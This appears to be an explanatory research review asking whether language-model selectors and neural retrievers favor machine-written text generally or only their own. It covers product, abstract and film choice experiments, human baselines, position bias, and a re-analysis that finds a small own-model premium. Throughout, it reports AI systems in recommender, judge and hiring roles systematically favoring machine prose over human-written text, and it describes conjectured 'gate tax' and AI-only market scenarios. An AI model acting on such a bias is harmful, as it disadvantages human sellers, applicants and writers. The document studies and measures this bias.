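# Do language models and neural retrievers prefer machine-written text in general, or only their own?

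## What is being asked and how a test can answer it

People use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, both to write text and to choose between texts. For example, a seller can have a model draft an advertisement for a lamp, and a shopper can ask a model which lamp to buy. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing whether LLMs prefer text that a model wrote, and whether the neural networks inside search engines do too.

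Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took 109 products from an e-commerce site, each with a human-written description. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reduce each description to a bare list of features, then gave a model that list and the product's title and had it write a new description. This produced two descriptions of the same product, based on the same facts. A model then read both and had to recommend one. The preprint, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), *AI AI Bias*, includes the instruction, which tells the model to choose even if the products are more or less identical. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, models chose it 89% of the time and people chose it 36% of the time.

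The *generator* is the model that wrote a text, and the *selector* is the model or person that picks a text. A selector "prefers" or "favors" a kind of text only in the sense that it picks that kind more often. Similarly, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use the word "self" in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

At least four hypotheses predict the choice of the machine-written description:

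1. The machine text is better, and a careful reader of any kind would choose it.
2. Language models share a taste for machine text, whichever model wrote it. This is a *general machine-text preference*.
3. A model favors its own text, beyond what that text's general appeal and the model's general leaning predict. The extra is the *own-model premium*.
4. A model favors text by its relatives, such as other models from the same developer. This is a *family effect*.

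All four could be true at once, each to some degree, so a good experiment has to measure how strong each one is. The answer also matters in practice, for example to job applicants. If models share the same preferences, an applicant can polish a résumé with any popular model and gain an advantage wherever a model screens applications. If each model prefers its own prose, the applicant has to guess which model each employer uses.

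### Which comparison separates what

To see how much of a preference better writing could explain, researchers give the same pairs to people who don't know which option a machine wrote. The *human baseline* is how often these people choose the machine-written option. Laurito and colleagues treat it as a plausible upper limit on the effect of real quality, because people should also respond to any real signs of a better product in the machine's prose. If people chose the machine-described product in 60% of pairs and a model chose it in 80%, only the gap of 20 share points (hundredths on the 0-to-1 scale of how often selectors choose an option) would count as bias. Laurito and colleagues call this gap *AI–AI bias*.

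The reasoning is sensible, but it can fail in two ways. Some of people's tastes in prose have little to do with quality, and a model might detect a real difference that people miss. The 2024 preprint acknowledges that LLMs may be "superhuman" shoppers.

It also matters what the selector is choosing. A *judge*, a language model that scores or ranks texts for quality, does its job when it rewards good prose. A selector that recommends a lamp because its description reads smoothly is using the prose as evidence about the lamp, which is much harder to defend. Scientific abstracts fall somewhere between because, as the preprint acknowledges, an abstract's style may be representative of the paper's style.

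If a model picks machine text more often than people do, that counts against the idea that the machine text is simply better. But it fits the other three hypotheses equally well, and the most common comparison in the field, a model's own text against human text, can't distinguish between them. Suppose model A picks its own product descriptions over the sellers' 80% of the time, while people pick them half the time. If models share this preference, model B also picks A's descriptions about 80% of the time. If A favors only its own text, B picks them about as often as people do. An experiment with A as the only selector would produce the same 80% in either case.

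The preprint shows how easily a preference for machine-written text in general can be mistaken for a model's preference for its own. Its subtitle was "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", but in its product experiment, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B chose GPT-4's descriptions 95% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 88% of the time. The published version dropped the word "own".

Definitions of self-preference can also blur the difference between favoring one's own text and favoring machine text in general. Panickssery and colleagues define it as favoring one's own outputs over texts from other LLMs *and* humans, and all three models they tested showed it most strongly against the human text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, avoid this by measuring a model's preference for its own résumés over human ones separately from its preference for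 its own over another model's. Most of the models strongly preferred their own résumés to human ones, but the preference over other models' résumés varied a good deal.

Adding B as a second selector helps, but not quite enough, because A may pick machine text more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. A better test uses several models and has each one choose between human text and text from every model in the set, including itself. Say that A picks its own text 80% of the time and B's text 75%, while B picks A's text 70% of the time and its own 65%. The own-model premium here is zero, even though A picks its own text most often. Both selectors pick A's text 5 points more often than B's, and A picks either model's text 10 points more often than B does. Those two differences account for all four rates, which they could not do if B had picked its own text 75% of the time. Żatuchin (2026),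 in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applies a two-way statistical model built on this logic to the data of Laurito and colleagues.

Testing for a family effect requires related models, and it requires leaving out every case in which a model judges its own text, since a preference for its own text would otherwise look like a preference for its family's. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with four families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The test holds the text fixed and changes the judge. For example, it compares the support Qwen's answers get from a Qwen judge with the support they get from the other judges. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers would not isolate a family effect, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and a perfectly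 fair judge would also favor them. In the paper's data, that second measure followed the strength of the writing almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that studies using scores can mistake something else for self-preference. If a judge scores its own answers above other models' answers, its answers may really be better. If it scores its own answers above the marks people give them, it may be lenient with everyone. The study therefore uses human ratings as the measure of quality, allows for how strict or lenient each judge is, and checks whether the judge still gives its own answers extra points. In the paper's illustration, a judge awards 0.8 points for each point of human-rated quality, plus 0.25 if it wrote the answer. Two answers with a quality of 0.5 then get 0.65 if the judge wrote the answer and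 0.40 if another model did.

Two problems remain even in a careful design. First, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue that generated text always mixes style with quality, so no comparison can fully isolate self-preference. Second, the two texts need to contain the same facts. Żatuchin gives the example of a question-answering study in which each model read a retrieved passage beside a passage that a model had written. A passage written by the same model that reads it repeats claims the model would already make, so the study can't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text that agrees with its existing answers.

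### How a model makes a choice, and why order matters

Laurito and colleagues ask the selector for a recommendation in ordinary prose, then use a second query to extract the number of the chosen item from the reply. If that query yields no clear choice, they mark the trial invalid and leave it out of the percentages.

Panickssery and colleagues take the model's answer from its token probabilities rather than from the text it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a choice between two options, they rescale the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the options so that they sum to one. For scores, they ask for a rating from one to five and average the five numbers, weighted by the probability of each. A model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 gives a score of 4.5.

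The order of the texts can decide which one a judge chooses. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because it comes first or second. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two texts, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Indecision alone would not normally produce rates above 50%. If a judge picks the text it prefers with probability *p* each time, independently, its two choices disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Awuni and colleagues use this ceiling as a test for position bias, and across their judges the choice reversed in 55.4% of pairs.

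For this reason nearly every careful study shows each pair in both orders and averages the results. A selector that always takes the first text then scores exactly 50%, so its habit isn't mistaken for a preference for human or machine writing. But averaging also makes a real preference look smaller. Laurito and colleagues describe a model that takes the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% chooses the machine text nine times in ten. Its average is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, although it prefers the machine text 90% of the time when it chooses by content. An average near 50% can therefore mean that a model has no preference, or that it has a strong preference but usually chooses by position.

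### Perplexity

One property of text comes up in nearly every attempt to explain these preferences. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a given language model. For a text *d* of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the usual formula, which Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, also use, is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

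where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. "The cat sat on the mat" has low perplexity, and "The cat sat on the theorem" has a higher one. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity depends on which model measures it. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to text from their own family (a perplexity of about 2) and −1.38 to text from other families (about 4).

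This complicates the four hypotheses a little, because they describe whose text a selector favors but not why. If a selector favors text that is predictable to it, it would probably favor its own text most, then text from related models, then text from other models, and human text least. That single mechanism would produce an extra preference for its own text, a family effect and a general preference for machine text.

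### Search models, which write nothing

A *neural retriever* is a search model that turns queries and passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks passages by how well their vectors match the query's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard design with two encoders, one for questions and one for passages, both built on the language model BERT. Each encoder turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. A passage's score is the inner product of its vector and the question's, calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. Because training can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together, a neural retriever can match a question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about its villain, which keyword search has trouble doing.

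That training usually relies on *relevance supervision*, meaning question–passage pairs that carry labels for relevant or not relevant. For a question *q* with one relevant passage *p*⁺ and several irrelevant ones *p*⁻, training adjusts the encoders to reduce

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

where *s* is the score. The quantity falls as the relevant passage pulls ahead of the others, which is why the method is called contrastive. Most of the irrelevant passages come free: in a batch of 128 questions, the right passages for the other 127 serve as wrong answers for this one. The labels give no reason why a passage is relevant, however. Huang and colleagues argue that a retriever can therefore learn to reward anything that relevant passages happen to have in common, including the way they are worded.

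In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term *source bias* for a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They paired existing human-written passages with a model's rewrites of them. For example, a passage that begins "Allele, also called allelomorph" was rewritten to begin "Allele, also known as an allelomorph". Since the meaning hardly changes, the rewrite can keep the original's relevance label, and a fair retriever should not systematically rank either version first.

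An encoder of this kind outputs a vector and cannot write text, so favoritism toward its own writing cannot explain what it ranks first. It may still be related to text-writing models in a looser sense. Dai and colleagues suggest that retrievers and text-writing models share a type of neural network, the Transformer, and similar methods of early training on large bodies of text. Training data may also link them. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that further training on machine-written text reliably strengthens a retriever's bias toward such text, while one set of human-written training passages pushed retrievers toward human text instead. It also reports that perplexity does not adequately explain the pattern.

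## Choice experiments with products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues modeled their experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2025, on studies of hiring discrimination. In one such study, from 2007, Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers identical job applications, some under Swedish-sounding names and others under Arab-sounding ones. Only the names could explain any difference in how employers treated the two groups.

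In the version with language models, the selector sees two descriptions with no names or other information about who wrote them, so the prose is the only clue to authorship. This is closer to what a shopping assistant would see in practice, but the comparison is less controlled than the Swedish one. Changing the name on an application leaves the applicant's qualifications the same, but replacing a seller's prose with a model's also changes how well the description reads, which could itself explain a different response.

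### How the researchers made the pairs

The three experiments covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers (93 in the actual runs, according to Żatuchin) and 250 films. The human texts were sellers' product descriptions, the papers' abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries, so they came from hundreds of people. Laurito and colleagues used five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model served as both generator and selector, which gives 25 combinations for each kind of item.

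The generators wrote the product descriptions from a title and a feature list. In their preprint, Laurito and colleagues quote a prompt that asks for an advertising description that is attractive to buyers. Because this tended to produce overstated descriptions, they also tried a plainer prompt without the title or the request to attract buyers, and models still favored the machine-written versions. GPT-4 wrote every feature list, so some of its wording may have carried over into the other models' descriptions.

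For the papers, each generator read the full text without the original abstract and wrote a new abstract. The models' abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals when the prompt didn't specify a length, so the prompt asked for roughly the original length. The selector then had to pick one of the two papers for a literature review.

For the films, by contrast, the generators received only the title and year and had to write a plot summary from what they had learned about the film in training. All the films were from before 2013. The selector recommended one of the two films for purchase.

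Each selector saw every pair in both orders. Laurito and colleagues accepted up to about 30% unclear answers and changed the prompt if more than half were unclear. GPT-3.5 made no clear choice in 44 of 220 trials with GPT-4's product descriptions. Order considerably affected some models' choices. GPT-4 took the first option in 73% of the film trials that used its own summaries, so its film rate may understate its preference.

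### What models and people chose

Laurito and colleagues collected human choices only for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written description.

| Item | Generator | People | Models | Difference in share points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
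| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People mostly preferred the sellers' product descriptions, while models mostly preferred the machine-written ones. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, all five selector models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Both people and models leaned toward GPT-4's paper abstracts and film summaries, but models did so more strongly. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was essentially no gap between people and models.

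Replacing GPT-3.5's text with GPT-4's raised the rate at which models chose the machine-written text by 23 points for products, 18 for papers and 14 for films. Among people, the rate rose by 7, 12 and 1 points. For papers, it rose two-thirds as much among people as among models, as one would expect if GPT-4 simply wrote better abstracts. For products and films, the models seem to have responded to something that people mostly ignored.

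### From a gap to a bias

A difference between models and people is not yet a bias. To get from one to the other, Laurito and colleagues rely on roughly this argument:

1. Both descriptions present the same item with equivalent content, so a consistent preference between them must come from the prose.
2. Prose style is poor evidence about the item. A selector that lets it decide is either drawing a bad inference or following a preference that has nothing to do with its task.
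3. People would respond to good evidence too, so the human rate limits how much of the preference it could explain.
4. Models choose the machine-described item more often than people do, so the excess is bias.

They treat the claim about prose style as a presumption that further evidence could overturn, and the human comparison is their check on it.

The film summaries don't have equivalent content. A generator given only a title and a year may describe different events from the ones in the Wikipedia summary, or make some up, and a selector could then prefer the machine's version because the film sounds better. Wikipedia's editors also write to record a plot rather than sell a film. The product experiment is much stronger on this point because the machine text starts from the seller's own facts. The abstracts fall in between, since two honest abstracts of one paper can emphasize different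 findings.

It is a little odd to call the product choices mistakes, because the buyer gets the same product either way, and a model with nothing else to go on could reasonably use the prose to break the tie. The preference still matters to the seller who loses the sale, and it could hurt the buyer when the products differ. But the experiments don't show how much worse a machine-described product would have to be before a model stopped recommending it. A model with a very slight preference for machine prose would score 100% if it acted on that preference every time.

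The human upper limit is the weakest part of the argument. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues recruited these research assistants through an online job board and call the exercise preliminary. Assuming each person judged the same number of pairs, the 12-point gap for GPT-4's film summaries would vanish if two of the six had chosen the machine text 36 percentage points more often. The 53-point product gap would vanish only if all six had chosen it 53 points more often. A larger panel could easily overturn the film result, but probably not the product result.

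People and models also did slightly different tasks, because the models had to choose while people could say that they had no preference. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the preprint reports that people chose the machine text 94 times, the seller's text 185 times and neither 42 times. The preprint's 29% rate for the machine text includes the undecided cases in the total. Leaving them out, as the researchers did with the models' unclear answers, gives 34%. The same correction raises the preprint's other human rates by 2 to 7 points. If the published percentages also include undecided cases, the correction would barely change the product gaps, but it could remove more than half of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts.

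The two versions of the paper also describe the human task differently. According to the published version, people chose the item they preferred, but according to the preprint, they chose the description they preferred. These choices could differ, because someone may well find a description overblown and still like the item.

### Other people, other baselines

Other human raters don't always agree with these six about similar kinds of machine-written text. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people who chose among competing advertisements clicked on the machine-written ones 51.14% of the time. If Laurito and colleagues' raters had chosen GPT-4's product descriptions at that rate, the gap would have been 38 points instead of 53, which is still larger than any gap for papers or films. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer the versions that a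 model had improved, especially for clarity. That is consistent with Laurito and colleagues' raters choosing GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, and it makes better writing a plausible explanation for part of the models' 78%.

The choice of human readers for comparison can even reverse the apparent direction of a selector's bias. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training with 516 college-educated general readers. When the models were prompted without extra training, the trained readers preferred the human writing for its quality by nearly eight to one. The general readers favored the machine writing, choosing it in 50–62% of trials depending on the model. A selector that picked machine text 40% of the time would look biased toward it compared with the trained readers, but biased against it compared with the general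 readers.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), a larger comparison of people and models, found the opposite gap on literary style. It used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage from one of Queneau's plainer tellings and a short instruction about the style. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two versions better matched a given style. When they had no information about who wrote each version, people chose GPT-4's 55.3% of the time and models chose it 49.4% of the time. By Laurito and colleagues' definition, that is an AI–AI bias of about −6 points.

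This task differs from choosing a product because the selectors judged the writing itself against a stated criterion, with no product to misjudge. Queneau is also a far more accomplished writer than the average product seller, and the book may have been in the models' training data. Still, the result counts against the claim that models always prefer machine text more strongly than people do.

### Yu's objections and the reply

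*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter the journal published in September 2025, praised the study but questioned its comparison with discrimination. The selectors had no information about who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface patterns in style, which Yu argued would not be a true bias between groups.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that description as an alternative. They suggest a halo effect, in which the style of AI text makes a model rate whatever the text describes more highly. They argue that this is still a faulty inference about the product and that it harms people just as much. They seem right about the harm, but the distinction matters for anyone trying to avoid it. If the style drives the choice, people can gain the advantage by learning to write in it, and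 a model that writes like a person loses it.

Laurito and colleagues had already raised another possibility, that models may be less likely to choose a product when its description shows signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, as human prose sometimes does. Machine prose would then win partly because it lacks those signs. They suspect that this contributes to the effect alongside a separate response to machine style, but they can't distinguish the two with their data.

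Yu also suspected that some of the human texts were simply less polished, particularly if amateurs had written them, and asked for comparisons with expert writing. Kulveit and colleagues answer that online sellers often hire professionals, that researchers work hard on their abstracts, and that many other sites reuse Wikipedia's text. The point about sellers is general and doesn't show that professionals wrote these 109 listings. The human raters' choices are a better answer, because they preferred the sellers' descriptions, so clumsy writing can't easily explain the product result. It remains a reasonable partial explanation for the result with abstracts, where the raters, like the models, preferred GPT-4's versions.

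Yu and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about what "effective" writing means. Yu suggested that models learn to imitate effective communication, so their preferences might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. In that case it is unclear whether the remedy is to correct the models or to give more people access to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that writing is effective only for a particular audience. If the audience is people, the models misjudge what is effective, because their choices differ from people's. If the audience is other models, LLMs do communicate more effectively than people, but that is the risk the study set out to examine.

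The reply is right that effectiveness depends on the audience, but it uses a handful of research assistants as the human standard. A shopper would probably care instead about whether the recommended product is the better one, which an experiment with two descriptions of a single product can't test.

### Newer models

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. No published study appears to have repeated the three experiments with models from 2025 or 2026, or to have shown the same pairs to a larger group of people. The closest studies differ in important ways.

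Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, choose between human and machine summaries of the same article. They kept only articles whose human summary was 95 to 105 words long, and asked for machine summaries of about 100 words. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the summaries was swapped. The models rarely chose the human summary. In most of them, the preference for machine summaries was strongest when the two summaries had few words and phrases in common. The preference extended even to summaries by a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It seems unlikely that such a small model consistently wrote better than people, but Fang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pairs, so better writing could still explain the preference.

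*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) covers much newer generators. People and one open-source model rated 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing who had written which. People rated the machine stories significantly higher on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and found no significant difference on the rest. The open-source model rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11. On novelty, the machine stories led by 0.70 points in the model's ratings and by 0.15 in people's.

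The contrast is weaker for creativity itself, where the model put the machine stories 0.10 points ahead and people put them 0.11 ahead. Only the model's difference was significant, because it gave nearly every story close to full marks and so its scores varied little. But the model favored the machine stories more than people did on nine of the 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but on several qualities the model gave full marks to every story by all five generators, which looks more like a general preference for machine text. The stories also answered different prompts, so nobody compared two versions of the same thing.

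*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) comes closer to real shopping. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought from a mock web page that listed eight products with their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Another model then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer, under instructions not to invent features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buyer. A few of the other changes were large, such as a rise of 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1.

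This study isn't a replication of the earlier product experiment, because its rewriting model knew the products' market shares and aimed its text at the buyer, and it has no human baseline. But it does help show how much prose counts when products differ in other ways, which the forced choices left open. It estimates that raising a product's rating by a tenth of a point would lift its chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%, more than the average rewrite did with any of the three buyers. A preference that decides nine out of ten choices between identical products may therefore decide far fewer when prices and ratings differ.

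### The "gate tax" and segregated markets

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways AI–AI bias could do serious harm. Both are conjectures based on the choice rates, and the experiments did not test them.

In the more conservative scenario, companies and institutions use models as assistants to sort through many offers, proposals and applications. If the assistants favor machine prose, people have to pay for a good model to write their pitches or accept worse odds. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". It would widen the divide between people who can afford the best models and those who can't. It would also be unfair to those who do pay, because they would spend money only to avoid being marked down.

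The size of the tax would depend on the price of a model that writes well enough. The product results suggest that the quality of the writing matters, since models chose GPT-4's descriptions much more often than GPT-3.5's. But they still preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions to the sellers' own, so a cheap model may provide much of the advantage. If free models come to write as well as GPT-4 did in these experiments, most of the tax would disappear, unless selectors keep favoring the newest models' prose. The advantage of using a model would also shrink as more sellers used one, and the disadvantage would then fall mainly on people who still wrote their own text.

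The more speculative scenario involves AI agents that trade on their own account. Their owners might keep the best models to themselves, so that ordinary people couldn't buy prose of the same quality. If the agents favored one another's pitches, they might gradually come to deal mostly with each other, and people would lose ground as sellers and trading partners. Lost sales would leave people with less capital and fewer opportunities, so their disadvantage would grow. This scenario requires all of restricted access, agents with wide freedom to choose their partners, and a bias that survives as models change. Laurito and colleagues tested only isolated choices, not repeated dealings in which a disadvantage could build up.

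Economic models of discrimination can help predict whether such a bias would last. Becker's classic model implies that perfect competition wears away the effects of discrimination over time, because a biased employer turns down good workers and loses money to rivals who hire them. Laurito and colleagues point to later models in which discrimination persists because markets have frictions or people don't reason perfectly. Their product experiment suggests a simpler reason for the bias to persist. A shopper whose assistant chooses between two identical lamps by the style of their descriptions loses nothing, and so has no reason to switch to an unbiased assistant.

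## Separating a shared preference from favoritism toward one's own text

Laurito and colleagues had the same five models write the descriptions and choose between those and human-written ones. Each of their three experiments therefore produces a 5×5 table, with a row for each generator and a column for each selector. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the selector chose the generator's text over the human text. In the five diagonal cells, the selector is judging its own text against a person's. If models favor their own writing, the values in those cells should be higher than expected from the rest of the table.

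Żatuchin ran this comparison in autumn 2026, using the counts in the original study's public code repository. Many of the 75 cells have several runs in the repository, so Żatuchin used the latest run that matched the published figure, and every cell had one. The selected runs contain 21,828 valid choices and 1,280 trials without a clear answer. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, and acknowledges that the result bears on that business. However, anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

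### A model with one term for favoritism

The statistical model is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the share of trials in which selector *j* picks generator *i*'s text over the human text. The baseline rate is μ. The generator effect *a*ᵢ is how much more or less than average generator *i*'s text appeals to every selector, and the selector effect *b*ⱼ is how much more or less readily selector *j* picks machine text of any origin. The bracket equals 1 when generator and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. Whatever remains in a cell is the error, *e*ᵢⱼ.

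An invented example with three models shows why the premium is hard to spot by eye. Let μ be 0.70, the generator effects −0.10, 0 and +0.10, and the selector effects −0.05, 0 and +0.05, with no error. The table gives the rates when γ is 0, with the new rate in parentheses wherever raising γ to 0.06 changes it.

| Text written by | Model 1 chooses it | Model 2 chooses it | Model 3 chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
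| Model 1 | 55% (61%) | 60% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 65% | 70% (76%) | 75% |
| Model 3 | 75% | 80% | 85% (91%) |

With γ at zero, no model favors its own text, but Models 1, 2 and 3 still choose their own text over human text 55%, 70% and 85% of the time, respectively. Model 3's rate is highest because it writes the most appealing text and also picks machine text most readily. Someone who tested each model only on its own text would probably conclude that Model 3 is strongly biased toward itself and Model 1 hardly at all.

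When the premium γ is 6 points, the diagonal averages 76% and the other six cells still average 70%. But Model 3 still picks Model 1's text more often (65%) than Model 1 does (61%). Checking whether each model picks its own text more often than the other models do can therefore miss real favoritism. It can also suggest favoritism where there is none, since Model 3 picks its own text more often than the others do even when γ is zero.

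Subtracting the two averages works because every row and every column contains exactly one diagonal cell. The diagonal includes each generator effect once and each selector effect once. In a table of *k* models, the remaining cells include each of those effects *k* − 1 times. Both averages therefore contain the same mix of generators and selectors, and everything except γ and some error cancels:

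$$\hat\gamma=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i y_{ii}-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}y_{ij}$$

This is also the least-squares estimate of γ. The shortcut needs a complete table in which the same models play both roles.

The subtraction can't show why a generator's text appeals to all the models, because *a*ᵢ includes both the quality of the writing and any taste the models share. Separating the two requires an outside standard, such as the human baseline or the human ratings that Spiliopoulou and colleagues include in their regression for judges.

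### Results for the five models

| Experiment | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | Exact *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | 0.689 | 0.670 | +0.019 | 0.14 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

Overall, models chose their own text about 2 points more often than other models' text, and the interval includes zero. The general preference for machine-written text is far larger, at least for products. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, depending on the selector. Every selector chose even GPT-3.5's descriptions most of the time, with rates from 55% to 76%. The two effects are closer in size for films, where models chose GPT-4's summaries only 12 points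 more often than people did and favored their own text by an estimated 5 points.

To find out how easily chance could produce such figures, Żatuchin shuffled the labels that match each generator to "its own" selector. Five selectors can pair with five generators in 120 ways, only one of which is the true pairing. Every pairing picks out five cells, one in each row and one in each column, so the generator and selector effects cancel just as they do on the true diagonal. If models respond to their own text no differently from anyone else's, the true pairing should be no more likely than the 119 false ones to produce a large premium.

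For products, 29 of the 120 pairings gave a premium of at least 0.013, so *p* is 29/120, or 0.24. For the pooled estimate, which applies the same shuffle to all three tables, 17 pairings gave a premium at least as large as the true pairing's (*p* = 0.14). For films, 8 did (*p* = 0.07), which is suggestive. However, if there were no premium anywhere, at least one of three independent tests would give a result this strong nearly a fifth of the time.

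Żatuchin also counted the generator rows in which the model that wrote the text selected it more often than any other model did. This happened in 4 of the 15 rows, and random pairing would give 3 on average.

### How small a premium could go unnoticed

A null result is informative only if the experiment would have detected an existing premium. Żatuchin checked this by simulation. He added a known premium to the diagonal of each fitted table, along with realistic noise, and ran the shuffling test. The *minimum detectable effect* is the premium at which the test gives *p* below 0.05 in 80% of the simulations. It was 0.034 for the three tables together, 0.045 for products, 0.046 for papers and 0.085 for films. The pooled test would have detected a premium of 0.05 in 97% of cases, although Żatuchin considers such power figures accurate only to within about 10 percentage points.

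The results put a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.042 on the pooled premium. An average premium well above 4 points is therefore unlikely for these models, but a smaller one could easily exist. Żatuchin's closing statement that the data "do not contain" a model preferring its own voice is slightly too strong.

Another reason it goes too far is that γ is an average over five models. If one model had a premium of 10 points and the other four had none, γ would be 0.02, almost exactly the pooled estimate. The test could easily miss a single model that strongly favored itself.

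GPT-4's feature lists for the products could also hide a preference for its own text. If GPT-4 favored traces of its own wording in the other models' descriptions, it would pick every model's text more often, and the statistical model would count this as a general preference for machine-written text.

A larger study could look for smaller premiums, and it would do better to add models than trials. The standard error of the estimate is

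$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\gamma)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}$$

where *k* is the number of models, *n* the number of trials per cell, *p* a typical choice rate and σ the variation between cells that no number of trials removes. By Żatuchin's calculation, five models with 3,000 trials per cell would detect a 5-point premium 85% of the time. Eight models with 200 trials per cell would do so 86% of the time, with 12,800 choices instead of 75,000.

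With three models, the shuffling test can never give a *p* below 1/6, because three selectors can pair with three generators in only six ways. Żatuchin's claim that three models are enough to detect a premium of 10 points therefore can't be right for this test.

### Why counting trials overstates the evidence

Żatuchin also fitted a more familiar model, a logistic regression that treats each of the 21,828 choices as a separate observation. The pooled own-model coefficient was +0.135 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of picking the machine text divided by the chance of not picking it). For a selector that would otherwise pick machine text 70% of the time, that is an increase of roughly 3 percentage points. The coefficient's *z*-value was 3.9, which would normally count as very strong evidence of a premium.

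But the choices within a cell aren't independent evidence of favoritism. Suppose Qwen tends to choose film summaries that contain a stock phrase Llama often uses. That quirk would affect hundreds of trials, all in the same cell, and running a thousand more would only measure the quirk more precisely. To establish favoritism, the own-text cells have to stand out from the others by more than quirks like this normally make cells differ.

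The cells' variance around the fitted values was 4.0 times what the randomness of individual choices would produce. The ratio was 7.4 for films, 3.7 for products and only 1.1 for papers. A common rough correction divides *z* by the square root of the overall ratio, which reduces it from 3.9 to about 2, so the evidence is borderline. The pooled coefficient also depends heavily on the films, which supplied 53% of the choices and were the only experiment with a positive coefficient.

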